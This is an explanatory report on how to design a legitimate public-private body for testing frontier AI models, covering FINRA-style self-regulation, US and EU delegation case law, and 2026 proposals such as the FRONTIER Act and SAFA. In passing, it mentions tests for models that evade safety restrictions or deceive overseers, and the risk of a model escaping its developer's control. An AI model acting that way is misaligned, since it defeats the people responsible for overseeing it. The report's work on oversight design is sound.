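# Designing a legitimate public-private AI testing body: public authority, due process, appeals, transparency and outside audit

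## What a public-private AI testing body is and why its legitimacy is disputed

A public-private AI testing body is a partly private organization, tied to government by a law or an agreement, that tests or audits the most advanced AI models and the companies that develop them. Several US proposals of 2026 would create one, but none had become law by early December. The idea comes from finance, where a private body polices stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. It is attractive because most of the people who know how to test these models work in industry, but the main objection starts from the same fact. A finding, meaning the body's written conclusion about a model or developer, could cost a company billions of dollars in delayed sales or let a dangerous model reach the public. Whoever is harmed by a finding will ask why an organization that AI companies pay for, and perhaps help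 to run, had the right to decide.

### Testing a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what the technology can do at the time. A charter needs a more precise definition, because the definition determines which developers the rules cover. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would cover any developer with a model whose training took 10²⁶ or more floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models on the market had passed that threshold by July 2026. Thomas admits that it measures scale rather than ability and wants a capability test to replace it eventually. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes a capability test in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026. A model would count as frontier if it passed certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, which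 are standard collections of tasks, and the testing body would update the set as models improve.

To test a model, testers pick a danger, such as the model breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They write tasks that approximate that danger, run the model on them with the tools a real user would have, and compare the result with a threshold. They may also check whether a model working on its own tries to get around its safety restrictions or deceives the people overseeing it. Auditors examine the developer instead, using its records and talking to its staff to learn how it chose its training data, who can access the model's files, and what it monitors after release.

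Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, see no settled science of frontier assessment. Benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes them. Results often come without any statement of their uncertainty, and a certificate issued one day proves little about a system that its developer keeps changing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026), a commentary on the regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed in June, found that OpenAI had worked out the preemption of other laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions on which everything else would rest. A developer that fails a test will therefore have real grounds to dispute the result.

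Governments turn to private experts for this work because they have trouble hiring their own. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not write statutes letting civil servants earn that much. Governments also have trouble paying for computing. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that fees from member companies could pay for evaluators and testing equipment without waiting for annual appropriations. Access to models matters as much as staff and funding. Outside testers mostly get access because a developer grants it, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. A body that developers had joined could make that access routine.

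### Three ways to combine public and private

Most US proposals copy the self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry-funded private body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government supervisor. The supervising office is the public authority and is accountable for any coercive power the private body uses. Thomas notes that Congress has allowed SROs in futures trading, electric-grid reliability and horse racing.

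The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory organization for US brokerage firms, which must join and fund it. FINRA writes rules for these firms, inspects them, investigates suspected violations, and can discipline or expel a member. Its rules have the force of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, supervises FINRA, reviews its rules, and can delete, add to or rewrite them. A firm that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

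A government can also license a market of private assessors. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to judge whether AI developers control their risks, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend dangerous models. The Cato Institute (2026) outlines a similar system, in which independent technical organizations would write and update the standards and accredited evaluators would test models before deployment. Competition might produce better tests than a single body would, but it might also make them easier, because an assessor known for strictness will lose customers if developers choose and pay their assessors. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the payment problem to credit rating before the 2008 crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

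In a public institute, government makes the judgments and contractors supply what the institute lacks. The US starting point would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026). Responsibility is clear in this model because an official signs the finding, but the institute depends on government pay and on politics. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the job.

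A testing body is likely to combine these hybrid models. For example, Hassabis wants a self-regulatory organization that also encourages a supply of outside auditors and works with the national laboratories on security testing.

### The Hassabis and Bessent proposals

Under Hassabis's plan, developers of frontier models would at first voluntarily share them with a Standards Body for review up to 30 days before release. The plan sets no minimum review period. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk domains, and the body would revise them perhaps every quarter. It would initially write them in consultation with the developers and later build its own secret tests, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", passing would become a condition of release in the US market, including for foreign and openly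 downloadable models. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies. Industry would provide most of the funding. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis added that independent members would hold a majority on the board, and said he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

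Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the proposal, and two other rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, called it thoughtful. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning who now runs a safety nonprofit, accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but told Kahn's readers that the proposal needed both a precise route to mandatory rules and independent audits of whether companies had met them. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, preferred a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with its own power to block unsafe models.

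Days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, much as FINRA does. The report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), ties the plan to AI companies' complaints about the improvised US restrictions on new models that June and to banks' worries about AI-driven hacking. Both industries would have had a larger part in setting safety standards. It was unclear what the body would assess, who would pay for it, and what exactly the SEC would do. The uncertainty about the SEC's role is a large gap because the SEC knows how to supervise an SRO but, as Thomas points out, has neither the technical staff nor the clearance arrangements to evaluate a model for cyber or biological threats.

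The White House circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO), but the order stalled, The Information reported in August (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarized the accord as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile pursued their own standards body, without government oversight.

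### What legitimacy means

Critics and defenders of these plans often mean different things by legitimacy. *Legitimacy and the Constitution*, a 2005 article by the constitutional scholar Richard Fallon, distinguishes three senses. A decision has legal legitimacy if the law authorizes it, moral legitimacy if people have good reason to respect it, whatever the law says, and sociological legitimacy if the people concerned actually accept it. A body can easily have one kind without another. For example, every developer might accept a voluntary testing body that has no legal power over any of them, or a statute might create a body that nobody outside the industry respects. For a charter, the useful definition treats legal authority as a precondition and combines the other two senses, so that a body is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its decisions, and do accept them, even when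 they lose.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the participation of the governed, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the decision-making process, meaning whether decision-makers are competent, open, accountable and willing to listen. Both were writing about the European Union, which, like an AI testing body, has real power and a weak electoral mandate. Schmidt also argued that good results can make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but that good procedure can't make up for either weakness, while corrupt or incompetent procedure damages both input and output legitimacy.

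Participation, procedure and results are thus sources of legitimacy, but none of them is the same as legitimacy. FINRA has a public majority on its board and a formal appeals process, but critics say it goes easy on the firms that fund it. Kahn cites a count by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators and so has a stake. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, while SLCG found at least 13 that it thought should have qualified. If that count is right, FINRA's board composition and appeals process did not ensure that it restricted high-risk firms.

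An AI testing body would start from a harder position. If it prevents a disaster, few people will credit it, because they won't see what it prevented. Measurement is still unsettled, so even specialists may disagree for years about whether its tests catch what matters. Under Hassabis's timetable, testing would nonetheless become compulsory only after proof of results, and the essay doesn't say who would judge that proof. Until the body has a track record, it has to rely on participation and avoid procedural mistakes, so its charter matters more in its first years than later.

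### Four audiences

Developers have to hand over their most valuable property and sometimes accept a costly delay. They want predictable rules, competent testers and no leaks to rivals. Their interests differ, though, because a cost that a large company can easily absorb may stop a small one.

The public has no contract with the testing body and rarely has a seat on it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect people to distrust a tester that measures only the risks companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations but wants democratic oversight to lead.

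Courts will look for a statute authorizing the testing body, a record of how it reached its decisions, and reasons for them. US courts will also look for proof that the government still controls any private body exercising government power. Industry support for the body won't count in its favor in court.

Foreign governments may find an American, industry-funded arbiter hard to accept, and the Council on Foreign Relations piece names Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo as likely doubters. Thomas would bind foreign developers to the rules without giving them votes or board seats, and defends this as normal because foreign companies list on US stock exchanges under rules they did not write. That answers the legal point but is less likely to persuade a government deciding whether to rely on the body's findings at home. Kahn's counterexample is drug approval, where many regulators rely on the US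 Food and Drug Administration because they trust its work, although they have no say in it.

A testing body can satisfy one audience and lose the trust of another. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would submit frontier models to the government up to 30 days before release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House went through the draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others on August 4 but had no plans to publish it. Those companies got a say in the kind of process they had been asking for, while the framework was kept secret from everyone else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom the headline quotes, objected that rules for so important a technology could not be both secret and voluntary. *Washington is keeping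 its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) also reported discontent among the smaller labs.

### What the body decides

"Testing" covers at least six kinds of decision, and they put different people at risk. If a charter sets the same procedure for all of them, some decisions will take too long and others will be made with too little care.

| Decision | What it does | Whom a mistake hurts | What it most needs |
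|---|---|---|---|
| Set a standard | Fixes what a model must pass, and often which models count as frontier | New entrants, if large firms shape it; the public, if it is too low | Open comment and government approval |
| Demand access | Makes a developer hand over a model, records or staff time | The developer, if secrets leak | A stated purpose, limits and secure handling |
| Issue a finding | Puts in writing what a test or audit showed | The developer, if it is a false alarm; the public, if it misses a danger | Evidence, reasons and a chance to answer |
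| Certify | Tells others that a model or developer met the standard | Anyone still relying on it after the model has changed | An expiry date and retesting |
| Recommend a block | Asks the public authority to stop or suspend a release | The developer and its customers; if it comes too late, everyone | A decision by a public official and a fast appeal |
| Expel | Ends a developer's membership | The developer and those who depend on its products | A full hearing and review by a court |

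Findings and expulsions can also have very different effects under different schemes. A confidential finding under a voluntary agreement is advice, but the same finding keeps a product off the market if the law requires a pass before sale. The effect of expulsion varies even more. A brokerage that FINRA expels loses its business, because membership is compulsory. A developer expelled from a voluntary AI body loses some prestige but no longer has to follow the body's rules, so the heaviest penalty on paper would least affect the company that cared least about safety.

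## Deciding what the body may decide and who holds the veto

A drafter has to settle the body's powers before its procedures, because the effect of a finding depends on those powers. From weakest to strongest, the body could advise, certify, make a certificate a condition of release, or block a release. US law requires little of a private body that only advises or certifies. If the body can make a certificate a condition of release or block a release, the law requires a public official who can overrule it, and recent decisions suggest that the official may have to act before the harm occurs.

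### A ladder of powers

A purely advisory body tests a model with the developer's consent and reports what it found. It needs contracts covering access and confidentiality, but no statute, because it exercises no government power. The developer may ignore the report, though officials may act on it.

A body that certifies also states publicly that a model or developer has met a standard. A developer without the certificate can still sell its product, at least at first. But if insurers, banks and federal purchasing offices all come to insist on one, a developer that is refused can lose much of its market even though no law requires the certificate. A sensible charter gives that developer reasons and a chance to contest them, even at this stage. Antitrust law also starts to matter, because competitors are helping to set the terms on which a rival can sell.

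The legal position changes when a statute forbids release without a certificate, because the government will then punish a developer that ignores a refusal. The statute must define which developers it covers and what the standard is meant to achieve. It must also give a public authority the power to approve, reject or change the body's decisions.

Blocking means ordering a developer to stop or withdraw a particular model. A private body can supply the evidence and recommend the order, but a public official should make and sign the decision under a standard written into the statute. A court should be able to review the decision afterwards.

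### Private nondelegation

The upper rungs fall under private nondelegation, the US constitutional principle that government may not give coercive power to a private body it does not control. Two Supreme Court cases about coal show where the limit lies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of more than half its miners agree on maximum working hours that would also bind other producers. The Court objected that the statute gave some businesses power over competitors whose interests were often opposed to theirs. Congress then passed a law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission approved, rejected or changed them. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers only assisted the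 commission, which set the prices itself.

An AI testing body could fall on either side of this line. Its largest members would be in much the same position as the coal producers of 1936 if they could impose a security requirement on smaller rivals and no official could change it. They would be closer to the producers of 1940 if they had to send a draft of the requirement to an agency that could rewrite it.

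*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied the principle to telephone subsidies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecom companies pay into a fund for underserved customers, and a private company prepares the financial projections used to set the quarterly charge. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme. According to Judge Duncan (2026) in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, it mattered to the Court that the FCC appointed the company's board and approved its budget, that the company had to follow FCC directions and made no policy, and that the FCC could review its work afresh.

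The Court described the company as "just doing arithmetic", but few testing bodies would have so limited a job. Deciding how much biological risk to accept in exchange for a more useful model is a policy choice. The more judgment a finding requires, the less a charter can rely on the argument that the private body only calculates.

### The horse-racing cases

The closest recent precedent for a new testing body is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit. In 2020 Congress empowered it to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety in thoroughbred racing, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress borrowed much of the design from the law behind FINRA. Appeals courts have since examined the Authority's rulemaking and its enforcement separately.

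The rulemaking provisions failed first, because they originally let the FTC reject a rule only if it was inconsistent with the statute or with rules already approved. When commenters objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's judgment. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts to consider the amended version have accepted it, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

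The courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority, partly through a contractor, can investigate people, subpoena their records, search their premises, fine them and sue for an injunction. An administrative law judge and then the FTC can review a penalty afresh, but an appeal does not automatically suspend the penalty.

The Sixth Circuit upheld these powers in 2023 against a facial challenge, which attacks a statute as a whole rather than one use of it. The court reasoned that the FTC's ability to write rules controlling every aspect of enforcement was enough to defeat the challenge. It reaffirmed its view in December 2025, in a unanimous opinion that called the Authority "subordinate to" the FTC, as Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reported.

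Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit on June 11, 2026, rejected that reasoning because Congress had given the Authority its enforcement powers by statute, and an agency cannot rewrite a statute through its own rules. Reviewing a fine later also did not put the FTC in charge of the investigation and search that led to it, and a person who settled might never reach the FTC. In one case, the Authority fined a veterinarian $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months over two buckets of a newly banned substance that he had forgotten in his trailer. The FTC declined to review the decision.

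The Fifth Circuit declared the enforcement provisions unconstitutional but put its ruling on hold, so the Authority kept operating in that circuit, except in Louisiana. By July 2026, the Eighth Circuit had not yet issued a new decision. Oklahoma and other states had asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the other side had until August 28 to respond, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026).

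A drafter can easily prepare for either outcome by putting the controls in the statute. That should satisfy both the Fifth Circuit, which wants them there, and the Sixth, which would accept controls that an agency could add later by rule. The same approach applies to demands for access as well as to penalties. A testing body that could compel a developer to hand over model files on its own authority would have much the same power as the investigators in the horse-racing case. The statute could instead require an official to sign each demand that a developer resists.

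Duncan also explains why FINRA's constitutional position is stronger than the Authority's, though he gives no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional. The SEC can investigate and sue on its own initiative, take over enforcement from FINRA, withdraw its registration, and remove its board members for cause. The FTC has none of these powers over the Authority. An AI statute that copied FINRA's membership rules and fees but not the SEC's powers would omit the feature courts have relied on most.

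### *Alpine v. FINRA*

The D.C. Circuit's *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024) exposed a gap even in FINRA's supervision. Alpine, a brokerage that ran into financial trouble in 2018, raised its account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. Customers complained to FINRA, and in 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had charged unreasonable fees and misappropriated customers' securities. The panel ordered Alpine to pay restitution and stop charging the fees, and expelled the firm.

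Alpine's appeal within FINRA suspended the expulsion but not the order on fees. FINRA then accused Alpine of violating that order more than 35,000 times and collecting over $4 million, and opened an expedited proceeding to expel it immediately. Alpine, which had already sued, arguing that FINRA was unconstitutional, asked the district court to halt the proceeding. The court refused, and Alpine appealed.

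The D.C. Circuit focused on the timing of SEC review. Most brokerages must belong to FINRA to trade, yet an expedited expulsion took effect immediately, and the SEC could review its merits only afterwards. The SEC could grant a stay in the meantime, but the firm had to show a strong likelihood of winning, and full consideration of a stay request had taken weeks or months in earlier cases. Even then, a ruling on the stay would not decide the merits. FINRA's lawyer said Alpine could reopen if it eventually won, but the court said this argument "blinks reality".

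The court held that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the merits of the expulsion or the time for seeking review had run out, but it allowed the expedited proceeding to continue. Judge Walker, dissenting in part, would have gone further. He reasoned that private citizens may not wield significant executive authority at all.

The majority's ruling was preliminary, rested on a limited record, and covered only expulsions in expedited proceedings. Later review will usually be enough for lesser penalties, because FINRA can return a fine or withdraw a censure. The court did not question expulsions that the SEC had already affirmed, and it left FINRA free to delay its own orders and the SEC free to make stays easier to obtain. It also left open whether FINRA's hearing officers are federal officers, whom the government would have to appoint as the Constitution prescribes.

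The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case, as Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement* reports. On April 23, 2026, District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's whole complaint. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts and held that FINRA is a private entity, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. The remaining count claimed a right to a jury trial, which Alpine would have to bring directly in a federal appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's 2024 decision protected Alpine only during the lawsuit, so it is better treated as a serious warning than as a settled rule.

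How far the warning applies to AI would depend partly on the developer, because the court limited its reasoning to firms that, like Alpine, had no other significant business. A wrongful three-month delay to one model might ruin a startup with a single product, though a company with a large cloud or advertising business would survive it. But even the large company could not recover its lost lead over competitors, whereas a brokerage can recover a fine. Where the law forbids sale without a certificate, the safest charter lets the public authority decide the merits before a refusal or expulsion takes lasting effect.

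### The European rule

European law also limits how much discretion a private body may be given. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had delegated the running of the scrap scheme to two private-law bodies. The Court of Justice held that an executive may delegate clearly defined powers if it can check their use against objective criteria, but not a discretion so wide that it amounts to making economic policy, because the delegate's choices then replace those of the accountable institution. The High Authority could refuse to approve the bodies' decisions, but the Court held that this was not enough to keep the delegation within those limits.

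The Court has since relaxed the rule somewhat. In 2014 it upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to restrict short selling in an emergency, because the legislation set detailed conditions and courts could review the decisions. However, that authority is a public agency, so the ruling offers less support for giving similar powers to a private body.

Under *Meroni*, a public authority could more easily delegate measuring whether a model can carry out a specified cyberattack than deciding how much risk of such attacks the public should bear. A charter designed to be accepted in Europe would therefore have the public authority set the acceptable level of risk and the testers take the measurements. This division also helps in the United States, because it makes the private body's job more closely resemble that of the FCC's contractor.

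### Delegating expertise but not sovereignty

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, sets out the case for private experts in an August 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The argument is that the government lacks expertise and makes rules slowly or, when it hurries, arbitrarily. It is also poorly suited to investing at the scale that the science of testing needs, and other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than a purely American agency. But Frazier calls the argument incomplete, because self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may not fully acknowledge.

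Supporters of an AI version of FINRA usually say they want to delegate expertise but leave the right to compel with the state. The private body would test and recommend, and an agency would make the final decision on anything that could keep a model off the market. The Cato Institute argues that loose supervision would leave a private body using public power without enough accountability, while tight supervision would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

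Securities regulation went through this change over several decades. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government held enforcement power in reserve, hoping never to use it. In 1975, Congress responded to gaps in self-regulation by giving the SEC much wider power over the exchanges' rules and discipline. The private organizations survived, but the government increasingly controlled the rules and decisions that governed their work.

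The Cato Institute would divide the work among several private bodies and agencies. A private body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, would set common thresholds and a minimum standard for evaluations. Private bodies could do the technical work, but a decision to compel disclosure, suspend a model or exclude a developer would either be made by an agency or take effect only after an agency had reviewed it. Congress would set the deadlines for that review in advance. The slow procedures would then apply only to decisions that could seriously harm a developer.

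This proposal limits delay better than a single body with every power would, but it has drawbacks. A general-purpose model may pose both cyber and biological risks, so its developer would have to wait in two queues and give two sets of outsiders access to its secrets. No existing agency is an obvious choice to handle loss of control, in which a model escapes its developer's restrictions. The Cato Institute itself warns that developers might seek out the most lenient body.

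The split also assumes that the agencies can judge the evidence they receive. If Frazier is right about how little expertise the government has, an official may have formal authority over the decision but approve whatever the testers send. Merlin Stein and colleagues compare auditing regimes in nine high-risk industries in *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (2024), and recommend that public bodies take a direct part when the risks are severe, the information is sensitive, and a company's safety claims are expensive to verify.

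For AI, the study proposes that public testers take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could handle audits of governance and security, as well as "black-box" tests, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The study estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for its share of the work, comparable to the staffing of nuclear safety. That figure is a rough guide because it is based on analogies with industries where measurement is more mature. But the study gives a drafter a reason to keep some of the testing, as well as the final decision, in public hands, because officials who run difficult tests themselves are better placed to spot a bad one.

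### How the FRONTIER Act divides the power

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes close to delegating expert judgment to private assessors while leaving authority with the government. It would require only the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire a licensed private assessor, called an IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It would report at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

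The Under Secretary would license the IVOs, set minimum requirements for their assessments, and revoke the license of any that lost its independence. The office could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. After a report, a developer would have 14 days to explain its response to the recommended corrections, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate.

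If an IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, after consulting the Under Secretary but without needing the Under Secretary's agreement. An order would require a written statement of facts and reasons, although a provisional one could come first in an emergency. This procedure would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk.

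This division should survive a nondelegation challenge better than the horse-racing statute has, because an IVO could not fine or sue a developer. It could refer violations to the Attorney General, who would decide whether to go to court. The IVO would still exercise a great deal of judgment, because the bill defines an acceptable level of risk as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and the IVO would have to make that comparison for a product that could be worth billions. This raises little constitutional difficulty while the IVO only recommends. If Congress later made a favorable report a condition of release, private assessors would be deciding how much catastrophic risk the country accepts, and both *Adkins* and *Meroni* would become much harder to satisfy.

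The larger weakness is that the U.S. House of Representatives bill would let a developer release a model despite a report of serious weaknesses. The developer would not need a favorable report, and the Secretary could act only when the danger was imminent. The bill also sets no deadline for the Secretary to answer a referral. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of issuing an order, but would not have to explain a decision to do nothing. State attorneys general who had opted in could also receive the referral, which would make it harder to suppress.

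Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, whose text is dated July 22, 2026, had not become law by early December. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, though a member could reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### Vetoes over a pass and over a fail

A veto is the power to stop a decision from taking effect. In the nondelegation cases, the people who sued had to obey a private body or were burdened by its decisions, so the courts have mostly asked who can overturn a penalty. A testing body can also do harm by passing a dangerous model. The developer won't appeal that decision, and members of the public may not know about it or be able to show a court that it injured them. A charter that let the public authority veto only failing results would protect developers from the testing body's mistakes but not anyone else.

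The veto over a fail and the veto over a pass need different designs. To overrule a fail, the public authority should decide the question afresh, using the testers' evidence and the developer's reply. To overrule a pass, it needs to learn about the decision before release, see the underlying results, and be able to order a retest. It also needs to be able to act when catastrophe isn't imminent, such as when a test left out a major capability or the model changed after testing. Unless its grounds are limited to ones like these, an official could use the veto over passes to punish a company for unrelated reasons.

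The hardest case to draft for is an agency that fails to act. Under the FCC's rules, the contractor's projections count as approved if the agency takes no action within 14 days, and the Supreme Court upheld the scheme. That default suits a routine calculation better than a decision to keep a model off the market. If a private refusal became permanent because an official missed a deadline, the model would be banned without any public decision. But a slow agency could let a dangerous model through if the refusal lapsed as soon as the deadline passed.

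Congress could write a short waiting period into the statute for every covered release. Companies planning large mergers in the United States already notify the government, normally wait 30 days, and may then complete the deal unless the antitrust agencies intervene. A developer whose model failed testing would likewise wait while the public authority decided whether to adopt the finding. Any longer ban would need an official's signature. But a failed model could be released if the official did nothing, so the charter should automatically send an unanswered case to a named superior before the period ends.

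A veto that is never used may be nominal. An unbroken record of approvals could mean that the testers do excellent work, or that the public authority lacks the staff, information or nerve to disagree with them. The SEC's veto over FINRA is real. As the D.C. Circuit noted, in 2021 the SEC set aside all the violations and sanctions that a FINRA hearing officer had imposed in an earlier case. The law may require less. In *Consumers' Research*, it mattered that the FCC had a chance to review and revise the projections, and the right to intervene may satisfy a court even if an agency seldom uses it, though the public has reason to want more evidence that the veto is real.

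A charter can supply some of that evidence by requiring the public authority to publish how many decisions it reviewed, changed and left unanswered, and to give written reasons for a sample of its approvals. The charter should not set a quota of reversals, because officials would then overturn sound findings to meet it.

The table below gives a starting position for each decision. The blanks are for the drafter to fill in, and the entries for a mandatory certificate assume that a statute sets a waiting period.

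| Decision | Who proposes | Who can overrule | By when | If the public authority stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set or change a standard | Testing body, after public comment | Public authority, which can approve, reject or rewrite it | ___ days (60 in horse racing) | The old standard stays in force |
| Demand access that a developer resists | Testing body | Public authority, which must sign the demand | ___ days | The developer need not comply |
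| Pass a model | Testing body | Public authority, which can suspend the pass or order a retest | ___ days before release, and later if the model or evidence changes | The pass stands until its expiry date |
| Fail a model, certificate voluntary | Testing body | Independent reviewer named in the charter: ___ | ___ days | The finding stands as an opinion, with the developer's reply attached |
| Fail a model, certificate required by law | Testing body | Public authority, deciding afresh | ___ days, within the waiting period | The case goes to ___ (named superior); without a signed decision, the refusal lapses when the period ends |
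| Recommend an emergency block | Testing body, within ___ hours of finding the danger (72 in the FRONTIER Act) | Public authority, which alone can issue the order | ___ hours | The model stays available; the case goes to ___ (named superior), and Congress receives an explanation |
| Expel a member, membership required by law | Testing body, after a hearing | Public authority, deciding afresh before the expulsion takes effect | ___ days | The developer remains a member |

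## Starting before there is a law

Congress has not passed a law creating a testing body, so the first one in the United States may start as an agreement among companies. No public authority oversees such a body, and it has no power over developers that don't join. It can bind its members only by contract, and antitrust law limits what they may agree on. A good charter sets out how the body will come under public control before developers must pass its tests in order to release a model.

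### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). News outlets had reported no launch by early December.

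According to a Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also spell out what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members thought that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, lacked the resources to keep up and wanted to add tests to its program, but they had not settled who would do what.

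Membership is also unsettled. The planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or most developers of open models, though later rounds could if their models became capable enough. SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to judge this, so three companies could end up deciding when their competitors come under the rules.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modeled SAFA on FINRA but have not set out any enforcement powers. They could not copy FINRA's power to put a firm out of business, because no law would require developers to join.

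The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Others under discussion for senior posts included Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The working group had not contacted everyone on its list.

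### The stalled order and the accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

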